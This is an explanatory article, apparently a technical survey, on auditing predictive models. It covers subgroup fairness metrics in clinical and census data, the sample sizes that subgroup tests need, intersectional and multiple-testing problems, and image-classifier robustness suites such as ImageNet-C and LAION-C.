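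The model meets demographic parity and is perfectly calibrated, but it fails equalized odds and predictive parity by wide margins. Improving the results for group D would require new information about its members. A developer could close the accuracy gap by reversing a random 37.5% of the answers for group C, which would lower that group's accuracy to 60% too. THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* criticizes existing fairness methods because they often do little more than lower performance for advantaged groups. The institute, which studies health care at the University of Cambridge, wants developers to report net benefit for each subgroup. Net benefit is true positives per person minus false positives per person, with false positives weighted by how harmful they are. If true and false positives count equally, the exact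 model has a net benefit of 0.40 in group C and 0.10 in group D. The random reversals would lower group C's net benefit to 0.10 and leave group D's unchanged.

Medical audits often find gaps that could have this innocent explanation. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* audits a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. The model's AUC was 0.90 overall, 0.95 for patients aged 18 to 49, and 0.85 for those aged 80 or older. The audit flagged the oldest group because its AUC was more than 0.03 below the overall figure. That group also had the highest death rate, 17.1%.

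*Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports a similar decline in AUC, from 0.93 in patients under 40 to 0.87 in those aged 85 and over. AUC tended to be lower in subgroups with more events (a correlation of −0.78, excluding Hispanic or Latino patients). The paper treats the figures as descriptive, and as evidence of neither disparity nor equivalence. That is the safer reading, because the AUC could be low either because outcomes are harder to predict in old age or because the model is bad at predicting them.

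The intensive-care audit's calibration results are better evidence of a fault. The audit flagged calibration gaps of 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points for patients of other or unknown race. A model that predicted every patient's risk correctly would have no such gaps, and recalibration can often remove them. But the audit made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some of the flagged gaps may be due to chance.

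### What the best model achieves in each causal setting

Pfohl and colleagues work out which fairness criteria the best possible model would meet, depending on why the groups' data differ. They define the best model as one whose score equals the true frequency of the outcome among people with the same recorded features, which may or may not include group membership.

How groups can differ depends on whether the features help cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. When the features help cause the outcome, as smoking does with lung cancer, the groups may differ by covariate shift, in which their features differ but people with the same features have the same risk. They may also differ by outcome shift, in which their features are alike but their risks differ because of an unrecorded factor. When the outcome causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, the groups may differ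 by label shift, in which the disease produces the same symptoms but is more common in one group. They may also differ by presentation shift, in which the disease is equally common but produces different symptoms. Real data can combine several of these shifts.

| Setting | Does a given score carry the same risk in every group? | Does equalized odds hold at every threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Not guaranteed |
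| Outcome shift | Only if the model uses group membership | Not guaranteed |
| Label shift | Only if the model uses group membership | Only if the model does not use group membership |
| Presentation shift | Only if the model uses group membership | Not guaranteed |

In none of these settings does being the best possible model guarantee equal performance on accuracy, precision or other common metrics.

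In the label-shift row, the more accurate model can have the larger gap. Suppose a disease affects 50% of one group and 10% of another group of the same size. In both groups, 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people have a certain symptom. A model that ignores group membership gives everyone with the symptom a risk of 63%. With a threshold of 50%, it flags 80% of ill people and 20% of healthy people in each group, so it meets equalized odds. But the true risk for someone with the symptom is 80% in the first group and 31% in the second. A model that uses group membership estimates both risks correctly and therefore flags nobody in the second group. This raises accuracy in that group from 80% to 90% but lowers the true positive rate from 80% to zero.

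An auditor who treats any failure of equalized odds as a fault would therefore prefer the model whose risk estimates are wrong. That may be the right choice if missing an ill person is much worse than a false alarm, but lowering the threshold for everyone would be a more direct way to miss fewer ill people.

### Reweighting the population before comparing

Pfohl and colleagues propose a "controlled evaluation" to find out how much of a gap comes from differences in the data. The tester picks a control variable, such as the features, the true outcome or the model's score, and weights each person in the whole population by the chance that someone with the same value of that variable belongs to the subgroup. This makes the population resemble the subgroup on that variable. The tester then subtracts the model's performance on the reweighted population from its performance on the subgroup. If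 the difference is zero, the control variable explains the gap.

For example, suppose a model is right for 90% of clear cases and 60% of borderline cases, whatever the patient's age. Clear cases make up 800 of 1,000 younger patients but only 200 of 1,000 older ones. Accuracy is therefore 84% for the younger patients, 66% for the older ones and 75% overall. Older patients account for 20% of the clear cases and 80% of the borderline ones, so reweighting the whole population to match their mix gives each clear case a weight of 0.2 and each borderline case a weight of 0.8. Accuracy in the reweighted population is 66%, the same as for the older patients, so the mix of cases explains all of their 9-point shortfall from the overall accuracy.

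Now suppose that the model is right for only 50% of borderline cases among older patients, but still for 60% among younger ones. Accuracy for older patients falls to 58%, which is 8 points lower than it would be for younger patients with the same mix of cases, but only 1.6 points lower than the reweighted population's 59.6%. The method understates the difference because older patients make up 80% of the borderline cases, so they are mostly being compared with themselves.

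Testers can avoid this by reweighting only the younger patients, but then each of the 200 borderline cases among them gets a weight of 4, so a few unusual patients can sway the result. Pfohl and colleagues chose the whole population as their reference because its weights can't become extreme. A method by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky limits the comparison to the kinds of people found in both groups.

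A comparison that controls for features is close to meaningless when two groups have almost no feature values in common. In the first example, everyone with a risk of 40% or 60% belongs to group D. Controlling for risk therefore compares group D with itself and finds no gap, however badly the model treats group D. Pfohl and colleagues note that in such data, controlling for the features appears to explain the gap whatever its real cause.

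They also point out that the method can't distinguish a poorly fitted model from a hard group. If the model in the clinic example guessed on every borderline case, it would get 50% of them right at any age. Accuracy would be 82% for younger patients and 58% for older ones, and controlling for the mix of cases would again explain the whole gap. Yet a better model could have reached 84% and 66%, so the poor fit lowers accuracy by 8 points for older patients and 2 points for younger ones. Controlling for the score has a similar weakness, because a crude score can correspond to the same risk in every group and still be seriously unfair. A tester therefore needs separate evidence that the model fits well, for instance from training a rival model on the same data.

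### What reweighting explained in simulated and census data

Pfohl and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data, where they had set the causes themselves. For each setting they generated 70,000 cases, using 50,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. They trained one model on the features alone, one on the features and group membership, and a separate model for each group.

The results largely matched the theory. For models that ignored group membership, controlling for the features explained the gaps only under covariate shift or when the groups had little overlap. Controlling for the true outcome worked only under label shift, and controlling for the score worked wherever the same score meant the same risk in every group. Using group membership generally improved the predicted probabilities except in the covariate-shift and little-overlap settings, though when the true positive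 rate rose, false positives often rose too. The simulation confirms that the method behaves as intended when the causes are known, which is seldom the case in an audit.

The second test used Californian records from the American Community Survey, a large US census survey, with people divided into six racial and ethnic groups. One task was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year, with base rates from 20% among Hispanic people to 50% among white people. The other was to predict whether a person with an income under $30,000 had public health insurance, with base rates from 29% among Asian people to 51% among Black people.

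For income predictions, differences in features such as age, occupation, education and hours worked explained much of the variation in performance between groups, and adding group membership improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance predictions, the features generally didn't explain the gaps, and adding group membership improved the predictions for nearly every group. People with the same recorded features evidently had different chances of being insured depending on their race or ethnicity, but the test doesn't identify the missing factor.

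The income task had one fairly clear fault. The same score corresponded to a different risk for the smallest group than for other groups. This group combined American Indians, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and made up less than 1% of the data. Adding race and ethnicity to a single model did not fix the problem, but training a separate model for each group did. The same records could therefore support better-calibrated scores for this group, so the problem was not that its incomes were inherently unpredictable. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the group may have had too little influence on the shared model.

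Explaining a gap does not by itself justify it. If discrimination kept people out of well-paid occupations, controlling for occupation would remove some of the effect of that discrimination from the comparison between groups. Pfohl and colleagues limit their conclusions to cases where predicting the recorded outcome accurately for each group serves fairness, but they do not settle which cases those are.

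### When equal results hide a fault

Wrong outcome records can let a model pass every comparison and still fail one group, as with arrest data skewed by policing. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) examines one way this happens in medicine, where doctors test some groups of patients less than others. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people in each of two groups have a disease. Doctors diagnose 180 in the first group but 100 in the second, where they order fewer tests, and everyone else is recorded as healthy. A model that reproduces these records perfectly would have no errors in either group when scored against them, so it would meet equalized odds, predictive parity and calibration. But it would miss 20 ill people in the first group and 100 in the second.

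A US algorithm used a faulty outcome measure, predicting patients' health costs instead of how ill they were. Reweighting the data doesn't help, because the outcome measure is still faulty.

Selection bias can do similar damage even if every record is correct. Its effect depends on what determined who got into the data:

- If selection depends only on features or group membership that the model uses, the best model still gives correct risks in the full population, though its average performance may change.
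- If selection depends only on the outcome, the scores are wrong, but a given score can still carry the same risk in every group. One of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations kept 80% of people with the outcome and 40% of those without it. At those rates, someone whose true risk is 50% would get a score of 67% in either group.
- If selection depends on both the outcome and the group, even that equality can disappear. Another simulation kept 80% of people without the outcome in both groups, but 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. Someone whose true risk is 50% would then get a score of 38% in the first group and 24% in the second.

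In the last case, the scores would match the outcomes in the selected data, so an audit of those data would find nothing wrong. The auditor would need to know how people were selected, or to collect outcomes from people who were left out. For undertesting, the auditor could arrange tests for a random sample of untested patients.

### Whether an unavoidable gap can still wrong a group

Even if no model can remove a gap using the available features, the gap may still be unfair to the group with lower accuracy, because someone chose which features to collect. Suppose a new blood test could divide the people in group D into those with a 10% risk and those with a 90% risk. The best possible accuracy for group D would rise from 60% to 90%, and its gap with group C would disappear. If the developer collected features that worked well for group C and never looked for ones that worked for group D,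 then group D is hard to predict because of that choice.

Such a gap is evidence about the data collection, and changing the model won't fix it. The evidence is also weak, because a useful new feature may not exist, may cost too much or may intrude on people's privacy. A new feature might even help group C more and widen the gap. Anyone making this objection therefore needs a candidate feature and some evidence that it would help.

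This reply seems right about what an auditor can conclude from the gap alone, but it doesn't excuse a developer who never looked. Improving the data for one group also doesn't have to harm the others. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added data from other sources to intensive-care models and found no considerable trade-off between overall and subgroup accuracy. However, the study added patient records, not new features. More records can improve a poorly fitted model, but the model still can't distinguish between two patients whose recorded features are identical.

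### Metrics that do not average

Overall accuracy is an average of the subgroups' accuracies, weighted by their sizes, so it must lie between the lowest and the highest. AUC does not work this way because it compares pairs of people, and many pairs include people from two groups. If $AUC_{g,h}$ is the chance that someone with the outcome from group $g$ scores higher than someone without it from group $h$, then

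$$AUC = \sum_{g,h} P(g \mid Y=1)\,P(h \mid Y=0)\,AUC_{g,h}$$

The usual subgroup AUCs compare people only with others in the same group. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) points out that overall AUC can be poor even if the model ranks people well within every subgroup. Suppose that in one group, people with the outcome score 0.9 and people without it score 0.6, while in a second group of the same size and base rate, the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. AUC is a perfect 1 in each group but 0.75 overall, because people with the outcome in the second group score lower than people without it in the first. A shared threshold of 0.55 would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

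Overall AUC can also be higher than the AUC in any subgroup. If everyone in one group has a 50% risk and everyone in another group of the same size has a 20% risk, scores that match these risks exactly give an AUC of 0.50 within each group, no better than chance. The overall AUC is 0.66, which is above chance only because the scores separate the two groups.

In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a "group-level AUC" that uses every pair with at least one member from the group. They applied it to PREVENT, an equation that estimates ten-year cardiovascular risk, with a test set of 166,088 US patients. The ordinary AUC was nearly the same for Black, white and Asian patients, at 0.772, 0.773 and 0.785. The group-level AUCs were 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710, which suggests that the equation ranks Asian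 patients poorly against everyone else.

But a second version of the metric, based on the concordance index, gave the opposite result. The index measures how often people who had a cardiovascular event sooner also had higher scores. Asian patients had the best figure, 0.840, compared with 0.765 for Black patients and 0.767 for white patients. The two versions also gave conflicting results for patients with public insurance. Their group-level figure was below their within-group figure on the concordance index (0.630 against 0.683) but well above it on AUC (0.825 against 0.676).

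The new metric can reveal a difference that ordinary subgroup AUCs miss, but it can't yet show which group the model serves worse. Like the other metrics, it can also differ between groups when the model is perfect. In the example with risks of 50% and 20%, exact scores give group-level AUCs of 0.70 and 0.73.

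## How many cases a subgroup test needs

Suppose the model in Google's tumour example truly misses 1 in 11 tumours among women and 5 in 11 among men. If a tester repeatedly drew new samples with 11 tumours in each group, only about 30% of the samples would show a statistically significant gap. For the other 70%, the tester would report "no significant difference", even though the model misses tumours five times as often in men.

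That 30% is the test's power, the chance that it detects a real gap of a given size. Researchers usually plan for 80%. The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true gap that a test with a given number of cases would detect with that power.

### The sample-size formula

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for planning an audit. With equal numbers in two groups, it becomes

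$$m = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,r_1(1-r_1) + r_2(1-r_2)\,]}{(r_1 - r_2)^2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true rates, and $m$ is the number of people in each group who count towards the rate. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of declaring a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power.

For miss rates of 20% and 30%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 people per group. All 290 must have the condition, because miss rates are calculated only from people who have it. If 5% of people have it, the auditor needs 290 / 0.05 = 5,800 people per group. Detecting the same gap in false positive rates would take only about 306 people per group, since 95% of them lack the condition, so a dataset large enough for that test may be much too small to compare miss rates.

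The required number rises steeply as the gap shrinks. Detecting a difference between miss rates of 20% and 25% would require about 1,090 people with the condition per group, or 21,800 people per group including those without it. Showing that a gap exceeds some tolerance also requires more people, because the calculation squares the gap minus the tolerance. For example, an auditor needs about 1,160 people with the condition per group to show that a 10-point gap is larger than 5 points.

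With only 30 people with the condition in each group, the power to detect a difference between miss rates of 20% and 30% is about 15%. The minimum detectable difference is about 33 points, so if one group's miss rate is 20%, the other's would have to be about 53%. More data on the larger group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on the group with the 20% miss rate, the auditor would need about 165 people with the condition from the other group to detect the 10-point difference.

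Singh and colleagues recommend sampling each group in proportion to how variable the metric is in that group, because equal group sizes are not always the most efficient. If a condition is a quarter as common in one group as in another, that group should supply roughly twice as many people. In their example with US census data, comparing true positive rates required about 1.6 times as many people as comparing selection rates.

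A perfect record in a small group is also weak evidence. If a model fails for 9.5% of people, there is a 5% chance that it will fail for none of the first 30 tested. A tester who sees no failures among 30 people therefore can't rule out a true failure rate near 10%. The usual shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of people tested, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 people without a failure.

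### What an audit of simulated patients could detect

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an audit for clinical risk models and tried to find when it fails. They used simulated patients, so they knew which disparities were present, but their results can't show how large disparities are among real patients. They generated groups of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and divided them by 15 traits, such as insurance, race and age, and by three pairs of traits, which produced 78 subgroup cells. The median cell had 308 patients in the test data, 54 cells had fewer than 500, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30.

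Their main measure was the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. They estimated that detecting a 5-point gap with 80% power takes roughly 8,000 patients per group, and none of the 78 cells was that large. In their table, power is 73% with 8,000 patients and 88% with 12,000, so the requirement is probably nearer 9,500.

The same table's minimum detectable effects are inconsistent with its power figures. With 1,000 patients per group, it lists a power of only 15% for a 5-point gap but a minimum detectable effect of 4.6 points, which would imply power above 80% for that gap. The most likely explanation is that the power figures are based only on patients who have the disease, while the minimum detectable effects are based on all patients. Quoting the two together would be misleading.

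The figures for individual traits don't have this problem. They are based on the number of patients with the disease in each trait's smallest cell, and they agree with the standard formula at a rate of 30%. Some of them are below, averaged over the 16 diseases.

| Trait | Observed gap (points) | Patients with the disease in the smallest cell | Minimum detectable difference (points) | Diseases with a significant gap |
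|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 50.9 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27.4 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 18.5 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11.3 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3.4 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance together | 70.3 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |

Neither age nor sex had a significant gap for any disease. The result for sex matches the simulation, which included no such disparity. For age, the observed gap was only a third of the minimum detectable difference, so the lack of significance is very weak evidence that no disparity exists. Race had a larger gap than food security but reached significance less often, because its smallest cell had about nine patients with the disease. The combination of race and insurance had the largest gap, but its minimum detectable difference was 102 points, which exceeds the maximum possible gap of 100.

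These minimums are only a rough guide to which gaps will be significant. Disability had a gap of 9.5 points and a minimum of 17, yet the gap was significant for all 16 diseases. This may be because the tests pooled three simulated cohorts and covered false positive rates, which depend on many more patients.

Testing the wrong features can also produce a falsely clean result, as small groups can. Roy and colleagues also tested a diagnostic that looks for the cause of a gap by altering features that may stand in for group membership. They gave it the wrong features in 48 runs where the model was at fault. It found no material disparity in 36 runs and attributed the gap to faulty outcome records in the other 12. Its output gave no sign that these results were wrong.

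### Fair on each trait, unfair on combinations

A model can pass a test on race and a test on sex and still treat Black women very differently from everyone else. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, illustrate this with a model that selects every Black man and every white woman but nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the selection rates are:

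| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 for race and for sex, but 0 across the four combinations of the two. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* names this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party, though it can arise without anyone intending it. The paper reports similar, if less extreme, violations when standard learning methods are applied to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 survey, describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fair often met the criteria for single traits but left substantial gaps between combinations of traits.

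Testing every combination of traits soon becomes impractical. Ten traits with two values each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 intersections. Even if people were spread evenly among them, a test with 5,800 people in each would need about 5.9 million people. Real traits often have more than two values. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example in which nine ethnic backgrounds, twelve nationalities and four other traits produce 2,592 groups, before including age.

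A model that makes any errors also cannot be fair to every subgroup that someone could define after seeing the results, because the people it got wrong are themselves a subgroup, with an accuracy of zero. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the audit to groups defined by fairly simple rules on protected traits. They prove that even then, finding the worst-treated group is as hard as a standard learning problem that has no known fast solution in the worst case. The same proof suggests a practical method in which a second model is trained to predict, from protected traits alone, whom the first model selects. If the second model does better than a constant guess, its rule describes a group with an unusual selection rate.

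They also say the amount of data needed grows only in proportion to the number of traits. This seems to contradict the figure of 5.9 million, but they multiply each group's gap by the group's share of the population. A gap of 70 points in a group that makes up 1% of people counts as 0.7 points. The weighted gap is much easier to estimate than the gap itself, but it provides little protection for small groups. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that with a limit of 1 point, a model could be wrong about every member of a group smaller than 1% and still pass.

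The weighting also discourages better sampling. If that group's share of the data rose from 1% to 2%, its weighted gap would rise from 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the model would fail the test without having changed. Kearns and colleagues have a good statistical reason for the weighting, since small groups are hard to measure. But a report shouldn't list a group as fairly treated if it passes because it is small.

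### False alarms and exaggerated gaps

An auditor who tests enough groups will find gaps that aren't real. If a model treats everyone equally, 78 independent comparisons at the 5% level will produce about four false alarms on average, with a 98% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. It limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, but makes real gaps harder to detect. Detecting the difference between miss rates of 20% and 30% would then take about 670 people with the condition per group instead of 290.

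A less strict option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that the auditor flagged by mistake. At a rate of 10%, about one flag in ten may be wrong. That error rate is often acceptable when a flag only leads to further investigation.

Repeated testing over time also produces false alarms. Roy and colleagues monitored simulated error gaps in successive batches of 1,200 patients. At the middle of three alarm settings, the monitor detected 40 of 48 real changes and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of three randomly generated cohorts, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A setting that works well for one hospital's patients may therefore work badly for another's, even if the disease and the model are the same.

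Choosing the largest gap in a table exaggerates the disparity, even if no significance test is run. Suppose a model is 80% accurate for each of ten groups, and a tester samples 30 people from each. The observed accuracies will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 7 points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest is about 22 points. With 300 people per group, the expected gap is still about 7 points.

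Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward bias affects the largest gap, the average deviation and other common summaries of group differences. For the variance across groups, they give the size of the error exactly:

$$\text{expected observed variance} = \text{true variance} + \text{average sampling variance}$$

In the example with ten equal groups, the true variance is zero, so all the observed variance is sampling noise. Subtracting an estimate of that noise corrects the figure on average. The bootstrap, the usual method of computing error bars, resamples the test data many times and adds more noise, so Lum and colleagues developed a second correction. On a standard set of US income data, the uncorrected measures showed statistically significant differences between groups, but the corrected one did not. This doesn't prove that the groups were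 treated equally, since some had fewer than 50 members.

### Ways to handle small groups

One option is to calculate intervals that are valid for all groups at once. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap to estimate how far the observed gaps are likely to be from the true ones across all the groups. Because the method accounts for overlap between groups, such as women and women under 25, it can be less conservative than a Bonferroni correction. They certify a group when they can show that its gap is within a limit, and flag it when they can show that its gap exceeds a limit. Since a false certificate does more harm than a false flag, they limit the chance of even one false certificate but control only the false discovery rate for flags.

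They applied this to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, divided by race, sex and age into about 50 groups (the paper gives both 48 and 58). With the false discovery rate held at 10%, they flagged nearly every group of people under 25 for a false positive rate at least 5 points above average. Among Black defendants, the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young. They also flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 because high-risk scores were less often correct for them. Northpointe had defended COMPAS on the grounds that its high-risk label is equally reliable for Black and white defendants, but these results show that equal reliability doesn't extend to every group.

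The guarantees require independent cases from the population of interest, a limited collection of groups and a large sample. In one simulation, intervals that should have covered every group's true value 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 cases and about 90% with 1,600. Low power was a bigger problem, as the method certified only 15% of the groups it should have with 100 cases and 71% with 1,600.

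Another option is to use data from similar groups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, used a test sample of 5,000 hospital records from people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Eight of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex had fewer than 10 people. Their method fits a regression that predicts each group's result from its race, age, sex and clinical characteristics, with an extra term for each combination. A penalty shrinks terms that the data don't support, so the estimate for older Hispanic women depends partly on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other older patients.

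The estimates were much closer to the truth than the usual ones, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and remained reliable. A 20% narrowing is a modest gain, equivalent to having about 56% more data, or roughly 9 people instead of 6. The method works best when small groups resemble related ones. If a model fails older Hispanic women in a way it fails no other group, the regression may hide that failure when it has only six records to work with. Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable variation in miss rates, but they concluded that the sample was too small, not that the model treated the groups equally.

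A third approach changes the test with the group's size. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use an ordinary large-sample test when there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, they use a Bayesian test, which combines the data with a prior (an assumption about which rates are plausible). The prior matters most when there are few data. With their default prior, if nobody in a group of six is selected, the group's estimated selection rate is 12.5%.

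An auditor can also use their method to check, before collecting any outcomes, whether a group is too small for any result to be significant. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, for example, the auditor cannot show that a group of fewer than 35 members is at a disadvantage, even if the model rejects all of them.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this work with a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. If a gap is 12 points and its interval runs from 3 to 21, the score is 3. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero. The score is meant to keep developers from sacrificing accuracy to close gaps that are only noise. But a score of zero can mean either a fair result or a tiny sample. Averaging over groups makes this problem worse, because adding many tiny groups lowers the average.

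When an auditor can neither certify nor flag a group, the conclusion depends on the burden of proof. Himmelreich and colleagues describe two options. An "optimist" considers the model acceptable until the data show that some group falls below a minimum standard, while a "pessimist" considers it unacceptable until the data show that every group meets the standard. Suppose the standard is 75% accuracy and a model is right for 24 of 30 people in a group. The 90% interval, about 68% to 92%, includes 75%, so the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. If the model were right for 800 of 1,000 people, both would pass it.

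Under the optimist's rule, a developer can benefit from not collecting data, because it is hard to prove that a model serves a group badly when the group has few records. In the paper's experiments on standard datasets, more data usually raised the optimist's score because it also improved the models. The pessimist's rule avoids this incentive, but a very small group could block a good model indefinitely. The paper's simple interval formula is also unreliable when measured accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a model is right for all 30 people in a group, the formula gives an interval of zero width and would certify 100% accuracy, even though the true figure could be near 90%. An exact interval avoids this error.

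The most accurate reports classify each result as certified, flagged or unresolved. If a result is unresolved, the hospital or employer has to decide whether to collect more data, restrict the model's use or accept the risk. That decision should depend on how much harm an undetected failure could do.

### Missing and guessed group labels

All of these methods require the auditor to know who belongs to which group, but many datasets lack that information or record it badly. Some auditors guess it from details such as names and addresses. Random errors in these guesses make the groups look more alike. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of people with a condition, and a model misses 20% of them in one group and 30% in the other. If 20% of the people in each group are wrongly assigned to the other, the apparent miss rates are 22% and 28%. The gap falls from 10 points to 6, and detecting it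 takes about 810 people with the condition per group instead of 290.

Errors in group assignment that aren't random can exaggerate a gap instead. Suppose each group has 100 people with the condition, and the model misses 20% of them in the first group and 30% in the second. The auditor wrongly assigns 20 of these people from the second group to the first because of where they live. If the model misses 10% of those 20 and 35% of the other 80, the apparent miss rates are 18% and 35%, a gap of 17 points instead of 10.

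Auditors sometimes use probabilities of group membership instead of firm guesses, so someone with a 70% chance of belonging to a group counts as 0.7 of a member. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) shows that the resulting estimates are still biased when the probabilities are not perfectly accurate. Earlier work calculated this bias only for average outcomes and selection rates. The paper extends the calculation to measures such as false positive and false negative rates, and gives auditors a way to estimate a plausible range for the error. Collecting more records with equally inaccurate probabilities would narrow the error bars without removing the bias.

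Dropping people with no recorded group, as Herlihy and colleagues did with their hospital records, is safe only if those people resemble the rest. Suppose 100 members of a group have a condition, 20 of them left the background question blank, and the model missed 16 of the other 80. The auditor would report a miss rate of 20%, but the true rate could be from 16% to 36%, depending on how many of the 20 excluded people the model missed.

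## Robustness test suites for classifiers

A robustness test suite is a fixed collection of altered or newly sourced inputs that lets developers compare different models' scores. The best-known suites test image classifiers, which name the object or disease in a picture. Most of these suites average the results of many separate tests into one score, which can hide a failure on one kind of picture.

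### How ImageNet-C and WILDS are built and scored

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019. They took the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and wrote programs that corrupt them in 15 ways. *BIRD* (2025) lists the four families of corruption as noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so the full test has 3.75 million images. The suite also has four extra corruptions, one from each family. A developer who has trained a model on the main 15 can use these to check whether any gain in robustness extends to corruptions the model wasn't trained on.

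The official score compares a model with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, then

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad mCE = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} CE_c$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more weight to corruptions that AlexNet handled well. If AlexNet is wrong on 90% of noisy images and 60% of brightened ones, an extra point of error on brightened images raises the score 1.5 times as much as an extra point on noisy ones. Many papers skip this step and report average accuracy.

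Either way, two very different models can have the same score. Here are two invented ones, with accuracy averaged over the five severities:

| | Fog | Each of the other 14 corruptions | Average of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Model B | 14% | 74% | 70% |

Model B is the better choice for a warehouse but would be a very poor one for a harbour. Averaging over severity levels also hides how accuracy changes as conditions worsen. Model B's 14% accuracy in fog could be 14% at every level, or 50% in the lightest fog and 5% at each thicker level.

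WILDS, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published in 2021, tests models on data from new sources instead of artificially corrupted data. It has ten datasets, including tumour slides from hospitals that supplied no training data, wildlife photographs from new camera sites and satellite images from later years. For some of them, the official score is a worst-group figure, such as the lowest accuracy in any region of the world. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), WILDS showed that large performance gaps remain on real distribution shifts, even for methods that excel on synthetic ones.

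Domain generalization methods try to train models that work on data from sources they have never seen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, found that earlier papers had compared these methods under inconsistent conditions. They built DomainBed, a common test with seven image datasets, and ran nine algorithms on it. Carefully implemented ordinary training, which minimises average error on the training data, did as well as the best specialised methods.

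The baseline also affects what a drop in accuracy means. Each damaged photograph in ImageNet-C has a clean original, but the 30,000 images in ImageNet-R, which include paintings, sketches and embroideries, have none. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) therefore compares accuracy on ImageNet-R with accuracy on ordinary photographs from the same 200 categories. A drop on ImageNet-R could come from the artistic style or from the artists having drawn harder examples.

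### What current models still get wrong

ImageNet-C has become a weaker test because developers now train image models on billions of pictures from the web, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection and easily found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions. A high score may therefore mean that a model copes with unfamiliar damage, or only that it was trained on similar damage. The difference is unimportant to a buyer concerned with blur, but it matters to anyone using the score to predict how the model will handle problems nobody has anticipated.

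Li and colleagues built a replacement with six deliberately odd distortions. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. They ran 58 models on more than 130,000 images in 16 broad categories. Scores on ImageNet-C had levelled off, but scores on the new test varied widely between models. They also varied within a single model, one of the large ones:

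| Images | Accuracy | After training on the same distortions |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The model averages 57% over the six distortions, but its scores on very few of them are close to that average. The last column shows that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to classify most of them, but not that training on distorted pictures would help with a seventh distortion.

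The test's designers chose the severities so that, at the highest level, either people or an ordinary model would do no better than guessing. An average score over all levels therefore depends heavily on that choice. In a laboratory, 19 people classified the same kinds of images. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, but people did better on the strongest vertical lines. The results are from mid-2025, and the two general-purpose systems tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now well behind the leading models.

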